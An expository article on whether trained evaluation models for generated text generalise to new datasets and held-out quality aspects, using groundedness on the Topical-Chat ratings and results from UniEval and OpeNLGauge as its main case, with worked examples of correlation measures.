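# Testing whether trained evaluation models generalise to new datasets and new quality aspects

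## Evaluation models, quality aspects and what counts as unseen

An evaluation model, or evaluator, is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of examples) to judge text written by other systems. Given a news summary and its source article, for example, an evaluator returns a number for how fluent the summary is, how coherent it is, or how well the article supports it. Each of these qualities, when named and defined, is called an aspect. Developers build evaluators because human rating is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures mostly count the words an output shares with a reference answer, which is a poor guide to quality when a good answer can take many forms.

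No training set covers every kind of text or every quality someone might want scored. Developers therefore train an evaluator on some datasets and aspects, test it on others, and report that it generalises if its scores still agree with human ratings. For instance, a developer might train on fluency and coherence and hold out groundedness, which is roughly how far a response is based on the knowledge supplied to it. How much such a test proves depends on what was new in it, and "unseen" covers several different situations.

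### The scoring function

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *X-EVAL*, write evaluation as a function:

c = f(x, S, a)

Here x is the text being judged, S is any other text needed to judge it (such as the source article or the conversation so far), a is the aspect, and c is the score. S can be empty for an aspect like grammar, which can be checked from x alone. Judging faithfulness needs S, because a text is faithful if it makes no claims that the source doesn't support. The model receives the aspect as text, usually a name and a definition of one or two sentences.

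Suppose x is "The museum opens at nine" and S is a notice giving the opening time as ten. The score c should be high when a is fluency and low when a is faithfulness, even though x and S are the same.

In practice c can be more than a number. OpeNLGauge (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) returns a score and a list of faulty passages, each with an explanation and a severity from 1 to 5. The prompt for X-Eval (Liu et al.) ends in a question such as "Is this response fluent?", and the score is the probability the model gives to "Yes" divided by the sum of its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, c is 0.75.

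### Where the training labels come from

Fine-tuning starts from a general language model, called the backbone, and a large set of worked examples. Each example presents x, S and a in a prompt, with the c that the developers want as the target answer. Training adjusts the backbone's weights to make that answer more probable. The developers' main decision is whose judgement to use for c.

Liu and colleagues pooled ten existing datasets of human ratings, covering dialogue, summarisation and data-to-text (turning structured records into sentences). They recast the ratings in four forms: a score to predict, a choice between two texts written for the same context, a ranking of three texts, or a yes/no question. This produced 55,602 training examples for Flan-T5-large, an open model with about 780 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

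Kartáč and colleagues used no human ratings. They prompted five open-weight models, of 27 to 123 billion parameters, to list the errors in a text that bear on one aspect and then to grade it from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent". The label was the average of the five grades, and a sixth model merged the error lists. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on about 38,000 examples labelled this way, and it learned to reproduce the five models' judgements at a fraction of the cost. *Themis* (2024) trained another eight-billion-parameter evaluator on a combination of human ratings and labels from OpenAI's GPT-4, keeping the examples on which the labels were more consistent.

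Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, that human annotation is hard to do at scale, which is why most of the evaluators they list were trained on labels from GPT models. They add that such labels can carry over the labelling model's biases, including a preference for its own output. The source of the labels also matters for generalisation, because a strong model can label any aspect that can be described, whereas human ratings exist only for aspects that raters were paid to score. Kartáč and colleagues could therefore cover almost forty aspects. But an evaluator trained this way learns the labelling model's interpretation of each aspect, and only a comparison with human ratings can show whether people share it.

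### Prompted judges

A prompted judge does the same task without the training. The user gives a general model a prompt containing the task, the definition of the aspect and the rating scale, and the model returns a rating. The prompt tends to look much like the guidelines for human raters. The practice has become common within a few years. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. They found prompted judges in 46% of the 2025 papers and human evaluation in 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against people.

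Prompting is flexible, since a new aspect needs only one new paragraph of prompt. Gao and colleagues list drawbacks that include sensitivity to the order in which two texts appear, a preference for longer answers, and results that nobody can reproduce once a company alters its model. Fine-tuned evaluators mostly have under 14 billion parameters, are cheap to run, and don't change. However, moving to a better backbone means training again from scratch. According to *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025), they also often generalise less well to tasks and criteria outside their training data. Tests on unseen aspects are meant to address this last criticism.

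The two kinds of judge also differ in what "unseen" can mean. An evaluator's developers have a list of the aspects in its fine-tuning data, and a held-out aspect is one that is not on the list. No such list exists for a prompted judge, because its original training may have included any amount of text about fluency, and perhaps rating exercises, and outsiders usually cannot find out.

### Measuring agreement

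Meta-evaluation means testing an evaluator. Researchers run the evaluator on texts that people have already rated, then compute how well the two sets of scores agree. Here are five invented responses, each with a human rating out of 5 and an evaluator's score out of 10.

| Response | Human | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 10 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. With h for the human ratings, m for the evaluator's scores and a bar for the mean,

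r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

The human mean is 3 and the evaluator's is 4. The human deviations are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and the evaluator's are −2, −3, −1, 0, 6. The products of the paired deviations add up to 19. The squared deviations add up to 10 for the human scores and 50 for the evaluator's, so r = 19/√(10 × 50), or about 0.85.

Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. If there are no ties, it simplifies to ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a response's two ranks and n is the number of responses. Here the evaluator swaps A and B but ranks the others correctly, so two responses are each off by one rank and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

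Kendall correlation compares how the evaluator and the human order each pair of responses. Five responses make ten pairs. The evaluator orders nine as the human did (concordant pairs) and one the other way (a discordant pair), so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. Pairwise accuracy is the share of concordant pairs, 9/10 = 0.90.

The same ten numbers therefore yield 0.80, 0.85 or 0.90 depending on the measure, so a Kendall figure from one paper is not comparable with a Spearman figure from another. The measures also react to different faults. If the evaluator had given E a 5 instead of a 10, Pearson would have risen to 0.90 and the other three would not have changed. Rank-based measures have the opposite weakness, because swapping A and B lowers them by the same amount whether the two are far apart or nearly identical in quality. All four ignore the overall level of the scores, so an evaluator that adds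 three points to everything keeps its correlation. This is harmless for ranking texts but quite bad for deciding which of them pass a threshold.

Measures of agreement depend on how they treat ties. If the human had given both A and B a 1, there would be nine concordant pairs, no discordant ones and one tie. Pairwise accuracy would be 9/9 if the tied pair is dropped, or 9/10 if the evaluator should have predicted the tie. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, argue that evaluators should have to predict ties. In the machine translation data they studied, human raters had tied up to 53% of the pairs, often because both translations were free of errors. In their example, the human scores for six texts are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gets one of the fifteen pairs wrong, and another gets six wrong because it gives different scores to the four texts the human scored 0. Yet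 Kendall's τ-b, the usual variant, is 0.78 for the first metric and 0.77 for the second.

There is also the matter of which scores to put together. A typical test set holds outputs from N systems for each of M inputs. One can pool all N × M scores, or correlate within each input and average the results, or do the same within each system. These are all segment-level correlations, because they compare scores for individual texts. A system-level correlation first averages each system's scores and then compares the N averages, which shows whether the evaluator ranks systems properly but says little about single texts. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, crossed these four groupings with the three coefficients and applied the resulting twelve measures to 32 automatic metrics. On a standard summarisation dataset, no two of the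 twelve ranked the metrics identically. Pooled Pearson was the best at telling metrics apart and gave the most stable rankings, while system-level measures generally did worse, which is not surprising given that such datasets contain a few dozen systems at most. Some papers do not state which grouping they used. (Five ratings, of course, are far too few for any of this, and a confidence interval around the figures above would be enormous.)

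### Seven things that can be new

An evaluator may be tested on new items, new systems, a new data source, a new task, a new answer format, a new name for an aspect, or a new concept behind the name.

The weakest form of unseen data is new items, which are texts drawn from the same pool as the training set but not included in it. The systems that wrote the texts can also be new, which matters because systems make characteristic mistakes. The clumsy output of 2019, for example, gives an evaluator little training on fluent text with subtle errors. Kartáč and colleagues sampled from over a hundred systems, from rule-based programs to recent language models, to get a wide spread of errors. A test set from a new data source is an out-of-domain dataset, for example forum threads when the training set used newspaper articles. The systems, human raters and rating instructions usually change along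 with the source, so an out-of-domain dataset tends to differ from the training data in several ways at once.

A new task changes what x and S are. In summarisation, S is a document and x is a shorter version of it, while in dialogue, S is a conversation and x is the next turn. The answer format matters less, but a model that has learned to give scores may still do poorly when asked to pick the better of two texts. Liu and colleagues trained on four formats partly because earlier work had found that training on varied tasks helps a model with tasks it has not seen.

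An aspect's name has to be distinguished from the concept it refers to, because in this field the two often don't match. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, reviewed 165 papers with human evaluations and found 204 different names for qualities. When they grouped the names by what the raters had apparently assessed, 71 criteria remained. "Fluency" alone corresponded to 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria. The exact counts should be treated with some caution, as the annotators agreed only weakly on which criterion a paper had measured. That weak agreement is partly a result of the same confusion, since just over half of the papers defined none of their criteria and the annotators often had little information to judge from.

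Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, show the problem with three papers from 2020 that all report "fluency". One barely defines it, another means grammatical well-formedness, and a third means grammar plus correct logic. They propose defining each criterion only by what would make one system better than another, leaving out the rating scale, the number of raters and the rest of the experimental design. Doing this across three surveys gave them 111 distinct criteria. Yang and colleagues later had to add six more to cover the papers they surveyed.

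A held-out aspect can therefore be an old concept with a new name, or a new concept with an old name. Both Liu and colleagues and Kartáč and colleagues count the same name in two tasks as two aspects. This is sensible for coherence, which in dialogue means that a reply fits the conversation so far, and in summarisation means that the summary's parts fit together. It is less convincing for an aspect like grammaticality, because a grammatical sentence in a summary would also be grammatical in a chat reply. Under this convention, a familiar concept can be counted as an extra "unseen" aspect.

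It is also unclear how much a model uses the definition it is given. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 gave almost the same scores under five kinds of description of the same criterion, which suggests that it relied mainly on the criterion's name. Inexperienced human raters did respond to the differences. The GPT-3.5 result may not carry over to newer or fine-tuned evaluators, since GPT-3.5 is an old model and was only prompted. Still, a developer who rewrites a definition but keeps the name cannot assume that the model now evaluates a different quality.

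A test can be new in only one respect. For example, a developer trains an evaluator on news summaries from six systems, which people have rated from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence and relevance. The same people also rated these summaries for "readability", and the developer keeps those ratings for the test. The items, systems, source, task and format are all familiar. The raters' guidelines define readability as "reads smoothly and contains no grammatical mistakes", which is almost the same as their definition of fluency. Readability is a held-out aspect by the usual definition, because no readability labels were used in fine-tuning. Yet an evaluator could ignore the new word, return its fluency score and perform very well. If the guidelines had instead defined readability as "a twelve-year-old could follow it", the concept would also have been new, and the fluency score might have been of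 little use.

### New texts and new questions

Most of the seven changes affect the texts. A new aspect instead changes the question asked about them, and the standard vocabulary of generalisation does not describe this well.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) sets out that vocabulary in a taxonomy of generalisation tests in language processing, which it uses to classify 619 experiments. One axis of the taxonomy is the kind of shift between training and test data. Any dataset has a distribution of inputs, p(input), and a distribution of correct outputs for each input, p(output | input). A change in p(input) alone is a covariate shift, a change in p(output | input) alone is a label shift, and a change in both is a full shift.

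Moving from news summaries to summaries of forum threads, with the aspect fixed, is roughly a covariate shift, because the texts change but the question asked about them does not. The criterion for success is clear, and one can describe the size of the change by comparing vocabulary, length or the mix of errors. In practice, the texts are seldom all that changes, since the same words may deserve a different label in the new domain. Hupkes and colleagues mention the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and a compliment in a mascara review. With evaluators, different raters working from different guidelines can have a similar effect.

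A test can also keep the texts and change the aspect. If the input is only x and S, this is a label shift, because the sentence about the museum scored high for fluency in training but should score low for faithfulness in the test. Hupkes and colleagues observe that when training and test data contradict each other like this, it is unclear what would count as good generalisation. The usual solution is to include the task in the input, which is what the a in f(x, S, a) does. The museum sentence paired with "fluency" and the same sentence paired with "faithfulness" are then two different inputs, each with its own correct score. This removes the contradiction and, in theory, makes a new aspect another covariate shift.

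I do not need more than the notation to see that something has been lost here, and the loss begins with overlap.

Some forum threads read much like news, so the training data contain at least a few examples that resemble the test data, but none of the held-out aspect. In a covariate shift, the correct output for a given input stays the same between training and test, but fine-tuning included no inputs that mention groundedness, so they have no earlier correct output to match. The evaluator can interpret the new word only from its definition, its resemblance to the trained aspects, and what the backbone learned in its original training. Where nobody has checked what the backbone learned, Hupkes and colleagues would call the shift an assumed shift.

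New aspects are also harder to sample than new texts. A researcher who wants to know how an evaluator does on forum threads in general can collect another thousand and estimate it, but there is no comparable pool of aspects to draw from. Liu and colleagues tested on 13 unseen aspects, and the average result describes only those 13 unless we can say what larger set they represent. There is also no agreed way to measure how far apart two aspects are. X-Eval turns the aspects' definitions into vectors and compares them to find related aspects whose scores might help with the target. But this compares wordings, and two papers can use similar words for different qualities.

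Finally, the label shift can return because the a in the prompt is only a short description of what human raters did, under instructions that the evaluator may never receive. If two datasets both supply just the word "coherence" but their raters understood it differently, the same input again has two correct scores. A fuller definition helps only to the extent that it matches what the raters judged, and Howcroft and colleagues found no recorded definition for 279 of the 478 individual evaluations they examined.

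## What groundedness means and how people rate it

Groundedness describes how a text relates to the knowledge its writer was given. Researchers call a text grounded in one sense if it uses that knowledge, and in another if the knowledge supports everything the text says. Most recent definitions use the second sense, but developers commonly test groundedness evaluators on human ratings that use the first.

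### Faithfulness, attribution and truth

The second sense is close to faithfulness. Suppose a text x makes the claims c₁ to cₙ, and S is the source. Then:

- x is faithful to S if S supports every one of the claims
- x uses S if at least one of the claims comes from S

A text with no claims at all meets the first condition automatically and fails the second.

Factual consistency is mostly another name for faithfulness. The training data of Kartáč and colleagues include consistency and accuracy for summaries, faithfulness for data-to-text, and factuality for answers to questions, all defined essentially as support by the input. Kartáč and colleagues compare faithfulness to precision (how much of the output the input supports) and a separate aspect, coverage, to recall (how much of the input appears in the output). Whether an output uses a supplied fact is therefore a matter of recall.

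A claim is properly attributed if the text cites a source that supports it. An answer can be fully supported by its source documents but badly attributed. *GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for judges of answers drawn from documents, lists a correctly reported fact with a missing or wrong citation as one kind of failure, and a distorted or unsupported claim as another.

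Groundedness differs from truth, which depends on the world rather than the source. Some of the tests by Muller and colleagues supply documents full of absurd information, and an answer that repeats it correctly should get full marks. Kartáč and colleagues require the source to support all the information in a summary, so they count a claim that is true but absent from the source as an error.

### The Topical-Chat ratings

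Topical-Chat contains about 11,000 conversations between people who had reading material to draw on, including Wikipedia pages, newspaper articles and fun facts from Reddit. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had people rate replies in these conversations to test their own automatic metric. They sampled 60 conversations, each cut off before a reply, and used simple rules to pick the fact most relevant to that reply.

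Each conversation then got six candidate replies, for a total of 360. One was the reply from the original conversation, and a person wrote another. The other four came from a single Transformer (the standard neural network design for language) trained on Topical-Chat. It produced one reply by always choosing the most probable next word, and three by sampling among the more probable words with different cut-offs.

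Five dialogue researchers rated the Topical-Chat replies, and three of them scored each reply. They first practised on 30 replies each and discussed the results, and Mehri and Eskenazi then revised the instructions. The raters were to score each aspect independently, for example by ignoring bad grammar when judging whether a reply was interesting. This guards against the halo effect, in which a rater lets a reply's overall quality influence its score for a specific aspect.

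The table shows agreement between raters as the average Spearman correlation over pairs of raters. The last column lists the names that *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gave the same aspects when it used the ratings to test its evaluator, UniEval.

| Aspect in USR | Scale | Agreement | Name in UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0–1 | 0.51 | Understandability |
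| Natural | 1–3 | 0.49 | Naturalness |
| Maintains Context | 1–3 | 0.56 | Coherence |
| Interesting | 1–3 | 0.58 | Engagingness |
| Uses Knowledge | 0–1 | 0.71 | Groundedness |
| Overall Quality | 1–5 | 0.72 | none |

For Uses Knowledge, raters saw the fact and answered the question "how well does the response use the fact?" They chose 0 if the response did not mention or refer to the fact and 1 if it used the fact well. The instructions did not tell them to check whether the response made claims that the fact does not support.

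Accuracy in general does not seem to have been a priority. The instructions illustrate the top score for Interesting with two replies about the film *Space Jam*. One calls it the highest-grossing basketball film of all time, and the other falsely calls it the highest-grossing film of all time. Those examples concern a different aspect, so they don't show how raters treated a distorted fact under Uses Knowledge. But Uses Knowledge is the only one of the five specific aspects that has no example replies, so raters had little other guidance. The top score for Interesting also covers any reply that "presents an interesting fact", so a reply stating the supplied fact could easily score highly on both Interesting and Uses Knowledge.

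The quality kept its meaning when it was renamed groundedness. Zhong and colleagues define groundedness as whether the response "uses that fact". *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) took both the ratings and the name from UniEval's public files, and *ReFeR* (2024) gives its prompted judges the original 0 and 1 descriptions under the heading "Groundedness". However, a reader who sees only the word in a results table could easily assume that it refers to unsupported claims.

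UniEval's training data show the same division. To teach groundedness, Zhong and colleagues paraphrased a sentence from the supplied knowledge as a good example and took a sentence from another conversation's knowledge as a bad one. None of these bad examples was a distorted version of the right fact, but for consistency in summaries they made bad examples by replacing names, editing numbers and swapping words for their opposites.

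Agreement is higher on Uses Knowledge than on the other four specific aspects, probably because the question is so narrow. On a second dataset, PersonaChat, which replaces the fact with a short description of the speaker, agreement reached 0.81. The labels are still coarse because three yes/no answers can average to only four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1). Many replies are therefore bound to tie.

Some of the conversations also have no fact attached, because Topical-Chat has a "no fact" option, and it is hard to say what a rating for using the fact means there. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Q²* that this was true of 8 of the 60 conversations, and left them out. Anyone who uses all 360 replies includes 48 from those conversations.

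On Uses Knowledge, the newly written human replies averaged 0.96, the original human replies 0.72, and the four sets of machine replies between 0.34 and 0.47. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that the new replies scored so high because their writers had the rating in mind, whereas people in the original conversations cared more about the conversation as a whole. A reply can be good without using the fact. The machine replies were often bad, averaging between 0.48 and 0.60 on Understandable, so the dataset probably contains few of the fluent but slightly wrong replies that make faithfulness hard to judge.

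### Four replies to one fact

Suppose someone writes that they saw an octopus at the aquarium, and the system receives the fact "An octopus has three hearts." Here are four invented replies.

| Reply | Uses the fact? | Faithful to the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Lucky you! An octopus has three hearts." | Yes | Yes |
| B. "Sounds like a fun day out. Was it busy?" | No | Yes |
| C. "Lucky you! An octopus has two hearts." | Unclear | No |
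| D. "Lucky you! An octopus has three hearts and blue blood." | Yes | No |

Only reply A clearly passes both tests. Reply B ignores the fact, so it gets a 0 for Uses Knowledge, but it makes no claim that could lack support. A bland reply like this is therefore ungrounded in the Topical-Chat sense but fully faithful.

Reply C fits neither of the raters' two descriptions. It refers to the fact, which rules out a 0, but few people would say that it uses the fact well. Under Zhong and colleagues' shorter wording, which drops "well", it seems more likely to get a 1. Reply D uses the fact but adds a true claim, that octopus blood is blue, which the fact does not support. It should get a 1 from a Topical-Chat rater but fail a strict test of faithfulness.

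An evaluator that judged faithfulness perfectly would score these replies 1, 1, 0 and 0. If raters gave C a 0 for Uses Knowledge, their scores would be 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores would be zero. If they gave C a 1, it would be −0.58. Real replies come in other proportions, and a set made up mostly of replies like A and garbled failures would give a much higher correlation. But neither a low nor a high correlation with these ratings would show how well an evaluator detects unsupported claims.

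Honovich and colleagues provide some evidence from real replies. Their metric, Q², measures factual consistency by generating questions from phrases in a reply, looking for the answers in the supplied knowledge, and comparing those answers with the original phrases. They expected a system that uses knowledge properly to use it consistently, so they compared Q² with the Uses Knowledge ratings for 260 replies and found a Spearman correlation of 0.46. The two notions evidently overlap in practice, but it is hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the definitions, because Q² also makes mistakes. On their own labelled data, it separated consistent from inconsistent replies 77% of the time. It also gives 0.5 to a reply that yields no usable questions and that the knowledge neither supports nor contradicts, so replies like B may not get the top score.

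Even researchers who study support have handled generic replies like reply B in different ways. When Honovich and colleagues collected examples of consistent replies, they skipped general chit-chat such as "Hi, how are you?", which they regarded as consistent but uninformative. BEGIN, a dataset from the same year for evaluating groundedness in dialogue, has a separate label for generic replies, alongside labels for entailment (the knowledge implies the reply), contradiction, hallucination and off-topic replies. *TRUE* (2022) reduces BEGIN's labels to two, treating entailed sentences as consistent and all others as inconsistent, so generic and hallucinated replies get the same label. Reply B counts as grounded if a reply only has to avoid unsupported claims, but not if it has to be supported by the knowledge.

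Dialogue makes this worse because much of it isn't meant to be checked against a source. One system in Honovich and colleagues' data was given a fact about purple, called purple "my favorite color", and then stated the fact correctly. Q² generated the question "What is purple?", extracted "my favorite color" as the reply's answer, and marked a mismatch with the source. A definition of faithfulness for dialogue needs a rule about opinions and small talk, because raters who aren't given one have to make up their own.

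### Answers drawn from documents

Much of the current interest in groundedness comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. Here groundedness usually means that the retrieved documents support the answer. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) prompts judges to score groundedness from 1 to 5, and defines it for a summary as how well the input context supports the summary, without "unsupported claims". Product documentation tends to use a similar definition. For example, Databricks' *Groundedness judge & scorer* checks whether the provided context factually supports a response, to detect hallucinations.

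*Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) turns this into a formula. For a question q with retrieved documents R(q), a sentence s in the answer gets

g(s) = 1 if at least one document in R(q) supports s, and 0 otherwise

and the groundedness of a set of sentences is the share with g(s) = 1. An answer with three supported sentences out of four scores 0.75. This gives partial credit, unlike a yes/no test of faithfulness, but the result depends on how the writer divides up the claims. If reply D put the hearts and the blood in separate sentences, the first would count as supported and the second would not. In a single sentence, the unsupported half would normally sink both. The study also checks sentences against the text on which the model was originally trained. The blue blood might well be supported there, which would help to explain where the claim came from without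 making it grounded in the retrieved documents.

Judgment Labs, a vendor of evaluation tools, uses the term differently. Its groundedness score is pass or fail, and a response passes if it follows the task instructions and does not contradict the retrieved material. Reply D would meet the second condition, since the fact does not contradict what it says about blue blood. Reply B would pass too if the instructions did not require the system to mention the fact.

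In this literature, completeness is a closer match to the Topical-Chat question, Uses Knowledge. Muller and colleagues define completeness as whether an answer contains all the relevant information from the documents, and they score it separately from faithfulness. They also say that there is no consensus on the criteria for judging such answers. Completeness is more demanding than Uses Knowledge, where one fact is enough, but a text scores lower on both if it leaves the source out. The lower score makes more sense for document-based answers, because a user who asks about a refund policy wants to know what the policy contains, while someone chatting about an aquarium doesn't need the fact about hearts.

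### Why test designers choose groundedness

Groundedness is a good test aspect partly because an evaluator needs S to judge it, so an evaluator that only recognises good writing should do worse. Such an evaluator would still have some success on Topical-Chat, because the newly written human replies had the highest average ratings on all six aspects.

The labels are also free, public and conveniently formatted, and the raters agreed more on groundedness than on the other specific aspects. A developer who left groundedness out of the training data can run the test in an afternoon. For example, Kartáč and colleagues use these ratings both as an out-of-domain dataset and as a test of an unseen aspect.

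Honovich and colleagues point out that factually inconsistent replies are usually fluent and well formed, so they can easily mislead users. This is a good reason to want evaluators that detect unsupported claims, but a weaker reason to use the Topical-Chat ratings. A company worried that its chatbot will invent refund terms needs an evaluator that rejects replies C and D, but an evaluator could match the Topical-Chat raters closely while accepting D every time.

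## Tests that hold out one aspect

The Topical-Chat ratings cover five specific aspects, so a developer can train an evaluator for some of them and test it on another. Zhong and colleagues trained UniEval for groundedness and held out understandability. Kartáč and colleagues did the reverse with OpeNLGauge, holding out groundedness and training for understandability among many other aspects.

### UniEval and understandability

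Zhong and colleagues put every aspect to UniEval as a yes/no question and calculated the score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", with the formula that X-Eval later used. This format let them also train on yes/no questions unrelated to rating. They first trained T5-large, a general language model from Google, on about 186,000 such questions, including whether one sentence follows from another and whether a sentence opens a news article. They then trained it for coherence, naturalness, groundedness and engagingness in turn, with 30,000 artificial examples per aspect, half good and half deliberately spoiled. With each new aspect they mixed in a few examples of the earlier ones, because training on all the aspects at once had made the model worse at some of them.

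To score understandability with UniEval, the researchers only had to change the question to "Is this an understandable response in the dialogue?" UniEval's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.380 (Pearson) and 0.468 (Spearman). USR, an older metric by Mehri and Eskenazi, produces several scores for each reply, and the one that did best on understandability reached 0.326 and 0.327.

UniEval averaged 0.533 (Pearson) and 0.577 (Spearman) on the four trained aspects, so it did worse on understandability, the held-out aspect. But understandability may simply be harder to predict, since the raters agreed on it less than on most aspects. They agreed least on naturalness, where UniEval scored only 0.444 and 0.514 despite being trained on it.

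Beating USR is also weak evidence of generalisation, because T5 might have answered the question just as well before it had learned any aspects. Another test by Zhong and colleagues includes a comparison with T5 at that earlier stage. They tested the summarisation version of UniEval on short descriptions of restaurants and hotels, a task absent from its training, and its Spearman correlations averaged 0.282. The same T5 model averaged 0.255 after training on the general questions but before training on any aspects. Training on four summarisation aspects therefore added 0.027, essentially all of it on informativeness and none on naturalness.

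They also trained separate versions of UniEval, each for one dialogue aspect, and compared each version's scores with the ratings for the other three aspects. The table shows the Spearman correlations.

| Trained only for | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.547 | 0.458 | 0.528 | 0.266 |
| Coherence | 0.468 | 0.607 | 0.474 | 0.235 |
| Engagingness | 0.427 | 0.477 | 0.596 | 0.431 |
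| Groundedness | 0.153 | 0.117 | 0.318 | 0.511 |

The naturalness version did almost as well on engagingness as on naturalness. An evaluator could get the same result by scoring good replies high and garbled ones low, whatever the question. If engagingness had been the held-out aspect, though, the result would have looked like excellent generalisation.

This shortcut works much less well for groundedness, where the naturalness and coherence versions reached only 0.266 and 0.235. The engagingness version reached 0.431, probably because the Topical-Chat raters scored replies that state a fact as highly interesting. Holding out groundedness is therefore a demanding test, but less so if the training data include engagingness. OpeNLGauge's training data include it, defined so that engaging responses contain "opinions, preferences, thoughts or interesting facts".

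### How OpeNLGauge learns from five larger models

Five open-weight models label OpeNLGauge's training data: Command R+, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 Nemotron, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 2.5. Each model has to list the errors before it gives a grade, and must justify any grade below "Excellent" with at least one error. The prompt also lists other aspects to ignore, because earlier research found that models confuse them.

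Whether a passage counts as an error depends on the aspect being evaluated. In one example from Kartáč and colleagues, a system answers a question about a character's mission in a story. The answer opens with "According to the summary provided" and later repeats itself in more detail. The aspect is conciseness, so the labelling models mark both passages as errors and the answer gets a "Fair", 3 out of 5. Neither passage would be an error if the aspect were factuality.

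For most tasks, Kartáč and colleagues took the outputs of four systems for each input and had each output judged on three aspects. This gave twelve training examples per input, in which the same text could get different scores for different aspects. The researchers converted the average grade to a scale from 0 to 100 and rounded it to the nearest five. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the results took six hours on a single graphics card. The fine-tuned model's prompt is much shorter than that of the five larger models but still defines the aspect, so the model can attempt an aspect it was never trained on.

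The averaged grades of the five larger models also work as an evaluator without any fine-tuning. Kartáč and colleagues call this evaluator the ensemble, and they fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to copy its judgements. They could therefore compare the original Llama 3.1 8B, the fine-tuned version and the ensemble on each test set.

### The groundedness result

About 10,000 of the 38,000 training examples came from dialogue, but none came from Topical-Chat and none had groundedness as the aspect. Topical-Chat is thus an out-of-domain dataset for every aspect, while only groundedness is also a held-out aspect. This is a useful design, because coherence, engagingness and naturalness show how the evaluator copes with the new source alone. These are the Pearson correlations with the human ratings:

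| Aspect | Backbone | Fine-tuned | Ensemble | Gain over backbone | Gap to ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness (held out) | 0.374 | 0.485 | 0.704 | 0.111 | 0.219 |
| Coherence | 0.225 | 0.531 | 0.622 | 0.306 | 0.091 |
| Engagingness | 0.415 | 0.622 | 0.675 | 0.207 | 0.053 |
| Naturalness | 0.222 | 0.522 | 0.599 | 0.300 | 0.077 |

The three trained aspects gained 0.306, 0.207 and 0.300, a mean of 0.271. Groundedness, the held-out aspect, gained 0.111, about two fifths as much. The gap is smaller in Spearman correlation, where groundedness gained 0.176 and the trained aspects gained a mean of 0.299. Part of the difference may be chance, because the dataset has only 360 replies.

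Kartáč and colleagues count nine dialogue aspects in their training data but describe only eight, which do not include naturalness. Naturalness is probably the ninth, since their notes on question answering refer to naturalness in dialogue. Without it, the mean gain on the trained aspects would still be about 0.26.

Groundedness may have gained less because it had less room to improve. The backbone started at 0.374 there, against 0.225 for coherence and 0.222 for naturalness, and a model that is already fairly good at something tends to gain less from training. Engagingness fits this explanation poorly, since the backbone started even higher on it (0.415) and still gained almost twice as much as on groundedness.

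The gap to the ensemble is more informative, because it does not depend on where the backbone started. The ensemble reached 0.704 on groundedness, its highest score on any of the four aspects, so the fine-tuned model's 0.485 is not close to the best possible score on these ratings. The fine-tuned model trails the ensemble by 0.219 on groundedness, about three times its mean gap of (0.091 + 0.053 + 0.077)/3 = 0.074 on the trained aspects. Fine-tuning covered 77–80% of the distance from the backbone to the ensemble on each trained aspect, and 34% on groundedness. With Spearman correlations, the shares are 84–88% and 53%.

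So there was plenty of room for improvement, and the fine-tuned model used much less of it on the held-out aspect.

### Why the gap might exist

The obvious explanation is that the model had no groundedness labels to learn from. But the models in the ensemble are also three to fifteen times larger than Llama 3.1 8B, and judging groundedness means comparing a reply with a separate text. An eight-billion-parameter model might do this poorly even after training on it. Fine-tuning a second copy with groundedness labels included, then comparing it with the ensemble, would test this directly.

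A result on another dataset makes model size a less likely explanation. QAGS contains human judgements of whether news summaries are factually consistent with their articles, and consistency was one of the trained aspects. The average Pearson correlation on QAGS was 0.247 for the backbone, 0.638 for the fine-tuned model and 0.684 for the ensemble. A model of this size can evidently learn to check a text against a source almost as well as its teacher models, at least for news summaries.

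The models may also have understood groundedness differently from the raters. Scores on this aspect varied widely across the five members of the ensemble. Llama 3.1 Nemotron reached 0.781 and Mistral Large 2 reached 0.658, but Qwen 2.5 reached 0.467, Command R+ 0.383 and Gemma 2 0.332. Command R+, with 104 billion parameters, did about as well as the untrained Llama with eight billion. On naturalness, by contrast, all five scored between 0.421 and 0.509.

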